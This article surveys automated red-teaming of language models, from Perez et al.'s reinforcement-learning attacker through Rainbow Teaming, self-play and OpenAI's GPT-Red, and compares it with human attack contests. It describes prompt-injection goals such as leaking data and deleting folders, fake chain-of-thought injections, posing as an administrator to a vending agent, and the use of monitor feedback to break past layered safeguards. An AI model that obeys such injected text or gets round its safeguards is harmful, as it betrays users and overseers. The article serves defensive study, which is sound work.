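*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used a language model to write half a million test questions for a chatbot, about thirteen times the number of attacks Anthropic collected from its 324 crowdworkers that year. Since then, researchers have rarely struggled to produce enough attacks, but producing varied ones is harder, because an attacker model that learns which attacks succeed tends to write the same few over and over.

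Success rates from before 2025 are out of date because the targets were far weaker than today's models. The narrowing still occurs, however, and OpenAI encountered it again in 2026 when it trained a much stronger attacker.

### Half a million questions

Perez and his colleagues at DeepMind used versions of one language model, Gopher, as the attacker, the target and the judge. The attacker wrote a question, the target answered it, and the judge scored how likely the answer was to be offensive. The attacker and the target both had 280 billion parameters. The judge was much smaller and was trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

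The researchers compared four ways of producing questions. The simplest was zero-shot generation, in which the attacking model gets an instruction but no examples. It was given the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the start of a numbered list, which it continued. Most of the resulting questions were ordinary conversation openers, but 18,444 of all the questions generated (3.7%) drew an offensive answer.

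In few-shot generation, the researchers added five of the zero-shot questions to the list as examples before generating each new question. They chose the five at random but strongly favored questions that had drawn offensive answers. A question whose answer scored 0.9 for offensiveness was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose answer scored 0.1.

In supervised learning, the researchers trained the attacker to imitate questions that had already caused failures. They stopped after one pass through the examples, because more training would have made the attacker copy them too closely.

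Reinforcement learning, the fourth method, lets the attacker learn from its own attempts. It writes a question, receives a reward based on the judge's score, and becomes more likely to write whatever earned a high reward. If r is the judge's probability that the answer is offensive, the reward is

−log(1 − r)

which is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. The researchers also subtracted a penalty when the attacker drifted too far from the text it produced before this training. Without one, they expected it to collapse onto a single high-scoring question.

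With the weakest penalty tested, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive answer, about eleven times the zero-shot rate. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because that question often drew an offensive answer.

The researchers measured variety with self-BLEU, which scores how many short runs of words each question shares with the others, so a higher score means less variety. Few-shot generation caused more failures than zero-shot generation, with about the same variety. Supervised learning caused about as many failures as few-shot generation, with less variety. Reinforcement learning caused the most failures and produced the least variety, although a stronger penalty gave questions about as difficult and as varied as a set written by paid human adversaries.

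The best method depends on what the developer wants to know. The zero-shot questions are closer to ordinary use, though not a random sample of it, so they are more useful for studying the frequency problem. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning is more like a determined person who has found an attack that works, but it reveals little about what other attacks might work.

Researchers can also redirect an attacking language model to a new harm quickly. Perez and colleagues changed the heading of the list so that the attacker asked the chatbot for phone numbers, and 3,206 of 100,000 answers contained one. Some belonged to real helplines, including a suicide hotline, which the chatbot gave out in the wrong context. The same approach produced only one home address, which was apparently made up.

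The researchers also had the model suggest groups of people the chatbot might insult. Someone still had to read the 10,000 suggestions, because they included groups such as gnomes and people who like brunch. But the list could also contain groups that the researchers would not have thought of.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows the attacks

Let x be an attack, y the target's answer and R(y) the reward. Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes x, and π₀(x) the probability that it did so before training. With a drift penalty, reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average of

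R(y) − β × log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible attacker under this rule has a simple form:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^(R(x)/β)

where R(x) is the average reward for attack x. Small differences in reward become very large differences in probability when β is small.

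Suppose an attacker can write three kinds of attack and initially writes them equally often. Kind A succeeds 50% of the time, kind B 40% and kind C 10%, and the reward is the success rate. The table shows the mix of attacks that training would produce at different penalty strengths.

| Penalty β (invented example) | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
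| 1 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 47% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | about 0% | 50% |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the success rate by only three percentage points, but the attacker almost stops producing kind B, even though B works four-fifths as often as A. This is mode collapse, in which the attacker puts nearly all its probability on one or a few kinds of output. With no penalty, B would eventually disappear even if A worked only slightly more often.

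Real training can narrow even faster because the attacker learns only from the attacks it writes. If A succeeds a few times before B does, the attacker writes A more often, which gives A more chances to earn rewards. The attacker can settle on A even if B would have been better.

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried two obvious ways to make the attacks more varied. A stronger drift penalty increased variety but reduced successes, as in the table. Making the attacker choose its words more randomly also helped, but not enough. Neither change rewards the attacker for trying new attacks, and an attacker can be quite random while still drawing from the same small set.

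### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues added a bonus to the reward for attacks that differed from everything the attacker had already written during training. One part of the bonus used self-BLEU, which compares wording. Another compared sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Repeated attacks lost the bonus, so the attacker had to keep producing new ones to earn it.

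In the invented example, suppose each kind of attack earns a bonus of w × (1 − its share of past attacks), with no drift penalty. If w is 0.3, the attacker settles at two-thirds A and one-third B, because A and B then each earn a total of 0.6, while C would earn only 0.4 even if the attacker had never used it. If w is 1, the mix becomes 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, and the overall success rate falls to 42%. The developer has to choose w, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight may depend on the model and the task.

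Their attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In one experiment, it added words to film reviews to make another copy of GPT-2 continue them offensively. The novelty bonus made these attacks more varied on both measures without reducing the number of successes. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the bonus increased both variety and the number of successes, apparently because more exploration helped the attacker find better attacks.

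They then attacked Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which was about fifty times the size of the attacker and had produced no toxic answers on a fixed set of test prompts. The attacker found 196 prompts whose answers the judge marked as toxic, though several of the published replies look clumsy but harmless.

### A grid with a place for every kind of attack

A novelty bonus rewards any difference between attacks, even a trivial one. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead specifies in advance which differences count. It uses a grid with ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination.

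The search takes an attack from one cell and picks another cell to fill, favouring those with weak attacks. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's category and style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the target's answer to the attack already in the cell. The program keeps the attack that led to the more harmful answer.

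This works partly because an idea that succeeds in one cell can be the starting point for attacks in another cell. Versions of the search that started from scratch each time, or revised attacks only within their own cells, did worse. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked on Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked on the less protected models Mistral and Vicuna.

The researchers also compared the grid with PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model keeps revising an attack on a single goal. Both methods used the same model to write attacks and the same public list of 100 harmful behaviours. The grid search elicited 41 of the behaviours with 1,000 prompts, and PAIR elicited 11 with 2,000. Self-BLEU, which is lower when texts are more varied, was 0.51 for the grid and 0.74 for PAIR.

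A full grid doesn't guarantee variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned off the similarity check, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of how similar the prompts are to one another, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had copied its most effective prompts into many cells with small changes. A report that all 100 cells contained working attacks would have been true but would have greatly overstated how many different weaknesses the search had found.

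Later methods still used the grid. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes one that scores candidate attacks before adding them to the grid and another that keeps a record of the attacks that previously filled each cell.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, divided risks much more finely. With GPT-4's help, they built a tree of risks that branched from eight broad categories into 2,255 specific descriptions. A language model combined these with six styles of questioning to write about 128,000 opening questions, about 57 per description. The program was more likely to pick descriptions that had come up less often, so no reward could concentrate the questions on a few of them.

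Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker on the human turns in Anthropic's 38,961 recorded attacks and used it to continue conversations that began with fixed opening questions. The fixed openings made collapse less likely, while the attacker could still adapt to each target. Over five rounds of questions, four of the six target models became steadily less safe on average.

Both projects can show how evenly they covered their own lists, which most human red-teaming exercises cannot. But the designers chose what to vary, and covering a threat model evenly does not show that it is complete.

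### Separating the goal from the attack

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI observed that language models are good at brainstorming varied attack goals but bad at finding attacks that achieve them. They therefore had one model suggest thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the answer urges daily exercise. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker to achieve whichever goal it received.

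Separate questions are especially useful for prompt injection. If a web page makes the model add an irrelevant link, a general "harmfulness" judge couldn't detect the failure, because adding a link is normally harmless. It is a failure only because the user didn't ask for the link.

The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward for attempts that differ from its earlier ones. Two attacks can differ merely because one is about theft and the other about fraud. To reward new tactics rather than new subjects, the researchers removed the part of each attack's embedding that reflected the goal and compared what was left.

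They multiplied the parts of the reward together instead of adding them. An attack that scores 1 for success and 0 for variety has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 for each, but its product is 0 instead of 0.25. Multiplication therefore stops the attacker from earning reward for attacks with no variety.

The researchers tried to get unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo with several methods, including plain reinforcement learning, as used by Perez and colleagues, and the curiosity method of Hong and colleagues. The variety scores in the table come from comparing embeddings, and a score near 0 means the attacks were nearly identical.

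| Method | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, bonus for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Separating the goals kept most of the success of plain reinforcement learning and made the attacks a good deal more varied. The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain, because the researchers trained each attacker only three times and the curiosity method's success rate varied by 42 percentage points around its average. They also thought the curiosity method's attacks looked much more alike to a human reader than the scores suggested.

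A bigger problem with the jailbreaking result is that the table counts an attack as successful if it drew any unsafe answer, even if it missed its assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether attacks met their assigned goals, the success rate was 15% for the version with separate goals and 3% for the versions with several attempts. The attacker had received two rewards, one for the assigned goal and one for general unsafeness, and had mostly learned to get the second. So the long list of goals widened the search much less than its length would suggest.

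The prompt injection experiment didn't have this problem, because the goal's own question was the only measure of success. Success rates ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 2% for prompting alone, and variety was almost as high as with prompting. The attacker had trained on injections in web pages, but it also succeeded with injections in text returned by other software tools.

### Training attacker and defender together

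In all of these experiments, the attacker learned while the target stayed fixed, so the attacker could keep earning rewards by repeating an attack that worked. In self-play, the target learns too. Once it learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another.

In the invented example, an attacker that has collapsed onto kind A would train the defender to resist A. B would then be the most effective attack until the defender learned to resist it too, and then C would be. Collapse does less damage here because it is temporary, as long as the attacker can still find B after a long period of writing only A, and the defender doesn't forget how to resist A while learning to resist B.

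Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model act as both attacker and defender. It rewrote a plain request to disguise it, then answered the disguised version. Half of the original requests were harmful, and the rest only resembled harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files instead of one that deletes them.

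A judge then decided whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The defender gained points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker lost the same number. The attacker also lost points if its rewriting turned a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse. Without the harmless requests, the defender could have won every round by refusing everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a more recent system that also includes harmless requests for this reason. Its attacker and defender are separate models that take turns learning.

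Liu and colleagues also prove that self-play would produce a safe model if it reached a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. The defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero against the attacks it faces. If any other prompt gave it a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

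The argument is sound, but "the attacker would switch" assumes that the attacker can find the prompt, which in practice is the entire search problem. Training can stop making progress because the attacker no longer finds new attacks, even though the defender still has many weaknesses. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge. And when the defender samples its answers, the argument covers only the average score for a prompt, so a prompt that usually gets good answers could still occasionally get a harmful one.

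In the experiments, self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied, as measured by embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker with the fixed defender produced less varied attacks as training went on, and it kept returning to requests about disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from.

The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, starting from a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two outside test sets, WildJailbreak and DAN (short for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak), and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

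| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting copy | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Meta's own safety-trained version | 68% | 53% | 98% |
| Defender trained on fixed attacks | 43% | 45% | 89% |
| Self-play | 24% | 40% | 81% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 6% | 5% | 47% |

Unlike the model in the last row, the self-play model in the fourth row could reason privately before writing or answering an attack, and it had extra training on ordinary conversation. The model in the last row looks by far the safest, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests. Comparing the third and fourth rows is more useful. Self-play cut successful WildJailbreak attacks by nearly half but helped only a little on DAN. This may be partly because the training requests came from WildJailbreak's own collection.

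### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red is an attacker model trained by self-play on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and used about as much computing power as OpenAI had recently used for the reinforcement learning stage of its GPT-5 production models. They say no larger safety training run has been documented. GPT-Red was trained mainly on prompt injection and less on jailbreaks.

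OpenAI built most of the training environments from tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, such as researching a question on the web, reading somebody's email or repairing code. At a chosen point, the system interrupts the defender's task and lets the attacker change something the defender is about to read, such as one search result, the body of an email or a few files. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside address or delete a folder. The attacker can't change the user's instructions or protected files, because a real outsider normally couldn't either.

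In other environments, the attacker writes the user's message and tries to make the defender break an instruction from its developer, such as never to reveal a PIN. OpenAI calls these attacks direct injections and calls those hidden in outside material indirect injections.

GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack before submitting it. It saves a draft to a file, runs the defender on it and revises the file based on what the defender did. In a trial with an untrained attacker, revising one attack repeatedly succeeded in more scenarios than making the same number of independent attempts, particularly when that number was large. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variations at once.

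The attacker is rewarded only if its final attack achieves the goal within the rules. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. For jailbreaks, a scoring guide rates how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Checks remove attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to translate it.

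Mode collapse also occurred in early runs with a single defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got round this by training the attacker against many defenders at once, each resistant to different attacks. In the invented example, one defender blocks attack A and another blocks attack B, so the attacker needs both attacks to beat both defenders. After one run against nine defenders, the researchers tried the attacks that had beaten each defender on the other eight. These attacks didn't always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for the weaknesses of the particular defender it faced.

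Smaller experiments also tested whether the attacker was only learning to beat the latest version of the defender. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI, the fake chain-of-thought attack. Reasoning models write a private chain of thought before they act. The injected text imitates this reasoning, and the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-Red produced such attacks only late in training, after cruder ones such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Other researchers independently discovered the same class at about the same time.

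OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably the best evidence that an attacker model can widen the range of attacks tested, because its search found a kind of attack that its developers hadn't given it, which they could then train against.

GPT-Red also worked outside its training environments, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did this by posing as a trusted administrator, an old trick among human fraudsters, though it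 had to find a version that worked on this agent.

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had done the same for earlier models over the previous six months. GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each new model, and only 0.05% of its direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the training didn't harm GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because a model trained to break other models would be useful to real attackers.

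A rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, 6,000 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. But the average doesn't show whether the successes were spread evenly or came from a few weak spots.

### Does resistance to one attacker carry over to others?

GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, so its resistance to GPT-Red is the least surprising result. In the invented example, a defender trained against an attacker that only writes attacks of kind A would reduce that attacker's success rate from 50% to nearly zero, but someone who thought of kind B could still succeed 40% of the time.

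Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 attacks from their grid search and tested it on 300 others from the same search. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. They then ran a new search against the newly trained model, and 39% of the attacks in the final grid succeeded. The new search used the same method and categories, but it could look for attacks the training had missed. Any success rate based on recorded attacks could therefore understate how often new attacks would succeed, even if the developer keeps the recorded ones out of training.

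An attack's success rate also depends on which model it was made for. In the same study, attacks developed against Llama 2 worked on it 95% of the time, while those developed against Mistral worked on it only 1% of the time. A developer that had tested Llama 2 only with the Mistral attacks would have thought that almost no attack would work on it. As in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, attacks made for a well-protected model tended to work on weaker ones.

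For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI report several results besides the 0.05%.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in scenarios from a human contest | under 4% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks from a specialised attacker | about 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
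| Recorded attacks by people in the same contest | 0%, after correcting one judging error |

The success rates differ so much partly because they come from different sets of attacks. OpenAI sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, so a high success rate on that set is less alarming. The researchers also warn that ambiguous cases and judging errors keep any model from a perfect score on some of these tests. Still, the specialised attacker's 4% success rate is about 80 times the headline figure, even though OpenAI knew about that class of attack and had trained against it.

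The results on the human attacks are encouraging because people wrote those attacks without GPT-Red's help. But they wrote them for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during the tests, though its training had ended with GPT-5.5 as its most robust opponent. Resuming that training with GPT-5.6 as the defender would be the counterpart of Samvelyan and colleagues' second search, and would show how far the 0.05% rises. OpenAI should be able to measure this, since it intends to train stronger attackers against its newer models.

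Some resistance does carry over. After Llama 2 was trained on grid attacks, PAIR's success rate against it fell from 14% to zero, although the training included no PAIR attacks. Liu and colleagues' self-play model also improved slightly on DAN. I would not treat these results as typical, since both involve small models and simple attacks.

A single attacker's success rate should therefore be treated as a lower bound. Judging errors aside, the best attack on GPT-5.6 works at least as often as GPT-Red's best attack, and the 0.05% figure sets no upper limit on its success rate. A second attacker raises the lower bound only if it finds an attack the first one missed, which is more likely if it is built from a different model. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so it may well have some of the same gaps as the GPT models it tests. It also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and requests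 for forbidden content, so a low success rate from GPT-Red is weakest as evidence in those areas.

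## People and machines attacking the same systems

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its attacker model GPT-Red had broken an older GPT model in more than six times as many scenarios as people had. That same month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute kept finding serious jailbreaks of a newer model, even though OpenAI had already used 700,000 hours of computing time to search for them. Both results can be right, because the two sides in such comparisons rarely have the same time, the same information about the target or the same definition of success, and changing any of these can change which side does better.

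### Crucible's volunteers

The comparison with the most users comes from Crucible, a free website where the security company Dreadnode lets anyone practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, the user has to extract a secret string that a chatbot has instructions never to reveal. The site can check the string automatically, so the results don't depend on a fallible judge. Users can type their attempts into a chat window or send them from a program, for which the site supplies sample code.

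Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. They treated each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the cases where they automated at least some of their attempts, and in 47.6% of the purely manual cases.

The researchers inferred each session's method from the logs, without assigning users to a method or asking which one they had used. They labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in any one minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. A classifier and then two language models sorted the less obvious sessions. The labels therefore partly reflect effort, since a visitor who left after five half-hearted attempts counted as a manual failure, while anyone who made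 2,000 attempts counted as automated.

Automated cases averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Mulla and colleagues describe these as averages per session, but they match the total number of attempts only if they are averages per case. About 5% of cases were automated, and these produced roughly three-quarters of all attempts. By these figures, people working by hand solved one challenge for every 17 attempts, while people using automation solved one for every 680.

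Automated attempts take little effort, so making 680 of them may still be worthwhile. But the higher success rate could come from persistence, or from the kind of person who automates, as much as from the method. The choice of challenges doesn't seem to explain it. If manual users had tried the same mix of challenges as the automated ones, with their usual success rate on each, they would still have solved only about 48%. Skill is a more likely explanation, because people who can write an attack program and care enough to do it would probably also do better than average by hand.

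Manual users were faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated attacks. That is nearly eight times as fast, although the paper's abstract gives 5.2. The difference is a selection effect too, as Mulla and colleagues point out. People rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, so nearly all the easy successes are manual. Their breakdown of speed by type of challenge is less reliable, because it includes a manual solving time for one challenge that, according to their own table, nobody solved by hand.

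Two of their examples show the difference in style. In one, a user got a chatbot to reveal its secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game. In the other, an automated session repeatedly varied its wording and database commands until, on attempt 614, it got a chatbot to reveal a hidden table in a database. Most people would have given up on that approach much sooner. On the hardest challenge, though, persistence helped very little. Users made 55,201 attempts on it, and the success rate was 6% with automation and 4% without.

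"Automated" also has a broader meaning here than in the experiments with attacker models. It covers any program a user wrote, including simple ones that try each variation on a list. Crucible therefore mostly compares people who used programs with people who didn't.

### One search program against several hundred people

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For part of this work, they compared more than 500 participants in an online contest with a single automated method, a search program they built. In this program, one language model rewrites promising attacks and another gives each result written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. The program keeps the better attacks and continues from them, for up to 800 queries per scenario.

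The human contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. Each combined a model, usually with a defence, and a prompt injection task from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. A standard recorded attack worked in none of the scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in all 29.

Counting a scenario as broken when at least one person succeeds favors the human group, because the search had one run at each scenario while up to several hundred people made independent attempts. If 200 people each have a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will. Nasr and colleagues say that the search's results varied a good deal from run to run, and they expect that several runs would have improved its score considerably.

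Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them. The third succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, about two scenarios more than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

Differences in the rules also favoured the machine. Where the defence was a filter, the search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer. Participants saw a made-up name for each model and didn't know whether it had a defence. They also had a reason to shorten their attacks rather than break as many scenarios as possible, since the contest awarded $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and took points off for length.

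The people therefore won with less information, although there were far more of them. The result is still useful to developers. Members of a crowd find attacks that others miss, whereas nothing makes up for the gaps in a single run of one program. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so starting several new runs would have helped more than extending one.

The search tried many disguises, including other languages, computer code, poems and fake system messages. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy, but the search was good at finding the known trick that worked on a particular defence. That was enough to get past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, which suggests that whether a tester adapts to the target matters more than whether the tester is a person or a program.

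### GPT-Red and the contest participants

The comparison of GPT-Red with human attackers uses scenarios from the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported on. Over about three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made nearly 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

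The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent messages, and the attacker has to write a marketing email that makes the agent mark a warning about a contract deadline as read. An attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. This rule makes the contest harder than most tests of prompt injection.

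A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model graded the final answer for concealment. Most scenarios used both. Participants could experiment as often as they liked before submitting an attack for a verdict, and they ran about four experiments per submission. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. A real attacker would seldom know so much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

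OpenAI built an internal replica of the contest and compared attacks on GPT-5.1 by people and by GPT-Red. The people's attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red's in 84%, or about 5 and 34 scenarios if the replica had all 41. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their goals.

If the replica is faithful, people who were offered prizes for finding failures missed most of what could go wrong in those scenarios. This is the strongest published evidence that an attacker model can find failures that a motivated crowd doesn't.

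The 13% is surprisingly low. Across the whole contest, people successfully attacked roughly 70% of the model-scenario pairs at least once, judging by the size of the benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues compiled from the successes. GPT-5.1 may have been much harder to attack than the average model in the contest. Some human attacks may also have failed on the replica for reasons unrelated to the model, since small differences in the simulated tools can stop an attack from working.

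GPT-Red also had the advantage of having trained largely against OpenAI's own models, while contest participants couldn't use what they knew about a particular model because the contest hid each model's name. It could also test drafts far faster than a person can type them. Contest participants together made an average of about 510 attempts for each pairing of model and scenario. A comparison at the same number of attempts would show how much of GPT-Red's lead comes from better attacks and how much from more attempts.

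OpenAI ran a fairer comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 given suitable instructions. In ten scenarios, each model tried to get a coding agent to leak data. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and generated less text, so its training added to the abilities of the model it started from.

Newer results suggest that the relative success of human and automated attacks changes once a developer trains a model to resist the automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with what was then the company's most capable model, reports results for both kinds of attack. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% on Astra. Gray Swan separately tested both models on 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The middle row of the table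 converts GPT-Red's figures to the same 15-attempt measure, on the rough assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, one attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-Red, at least one success in 15 (calculated) | 44% | 3% |
| Attacks from Gray Swan's contests, at least one success in 15 | 27.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-Red's attacks look more dangerous than the contest attacks against the older model, and less dangerous against Astra, the newer one. OpenAI kept using GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so a larger improvement against GPT-Red is expected. The exact ratios mean little, because the two sets use different scenarios and the calculated row overstates GPT-Red's success if some scenarios are much easier than others. But the contest attacks came from people who had never seen Astra, and those attacks still had about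 a one in twelve chance of succeeding within 15 tries.

People also keep writing new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a model from the American company Reflection AI, lists six rounds of the contest held between late 2025 and August 2026. Each round can supply attacks that GPT-Red's training didn't include.

### The long search and the UK institute's experts

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks of the whole product, including its safeguard classifiers. The company worries about these much more than narrow ones because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attack needs 100 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of getting past the safeguards, all 100 would get through only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same method works on every step.

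The automated search used several methods, including reinforcement learning, and took the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed rental price of a dollar an hour, that would cost over $700,000.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks in which the model may use tools hundreds of times. The company wanted to know whether the jailbreak would get past the safeguards and whether the model would still be good at hacking, since some jailbreaks leave a model confused. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. With blocking turned on, it completed 10.0% with the jailbreak, which fell to zero after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

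That zero applies to one attack after the developer had studied it and fixed the weakness. It doesn't measure how a new search would do against the improved system, which is what an outsider would most like to know. When Samvelyan and colleagues repeated their grid search on a newly trained Llama 2, the success rate rose from almost nothing back to 39%.

The UK institute's experts did something close to that second search. They tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI changed it in response to their findings. In every round, they found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, including some that worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's hacking performance on public benchmarks.

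These repeated successes are stronger evidence than one successful attack would be, because the experts were attacking a system that OpenAI had just repaired, and each repair left other ways in. They had also broken the previous model, GPT-5.5. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking queries OpenAI had provided.

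### Privileged access and the timing of fixes

The experts had information that ordinary attackers don't get. GPT-5.6's safeguards include a monitor, a separate model that checks whether an answer breaks the rules. The institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

This kind of feedback can greatly shorten a search. For example, an attack might need the right phrasing for each of three layers of defence, with ten possible phrasings per layer and only one that gets through. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt can solve the layers one at a time, in at most 30 tries, while one who sees only "blocked" may have to try all 1,000 combinations. Real safeguards aren't this tidy, but the example shows why "within hours" can't be read as the time an outsider would need.

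OpenAI gives testers this access on purpose, because a developer would rather find a weakness quickly than measure how long an outsider would take to find it. The test therefore can't be used to estimate that time. Outsiders also have advantages over testers, since there are many more of them and they can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

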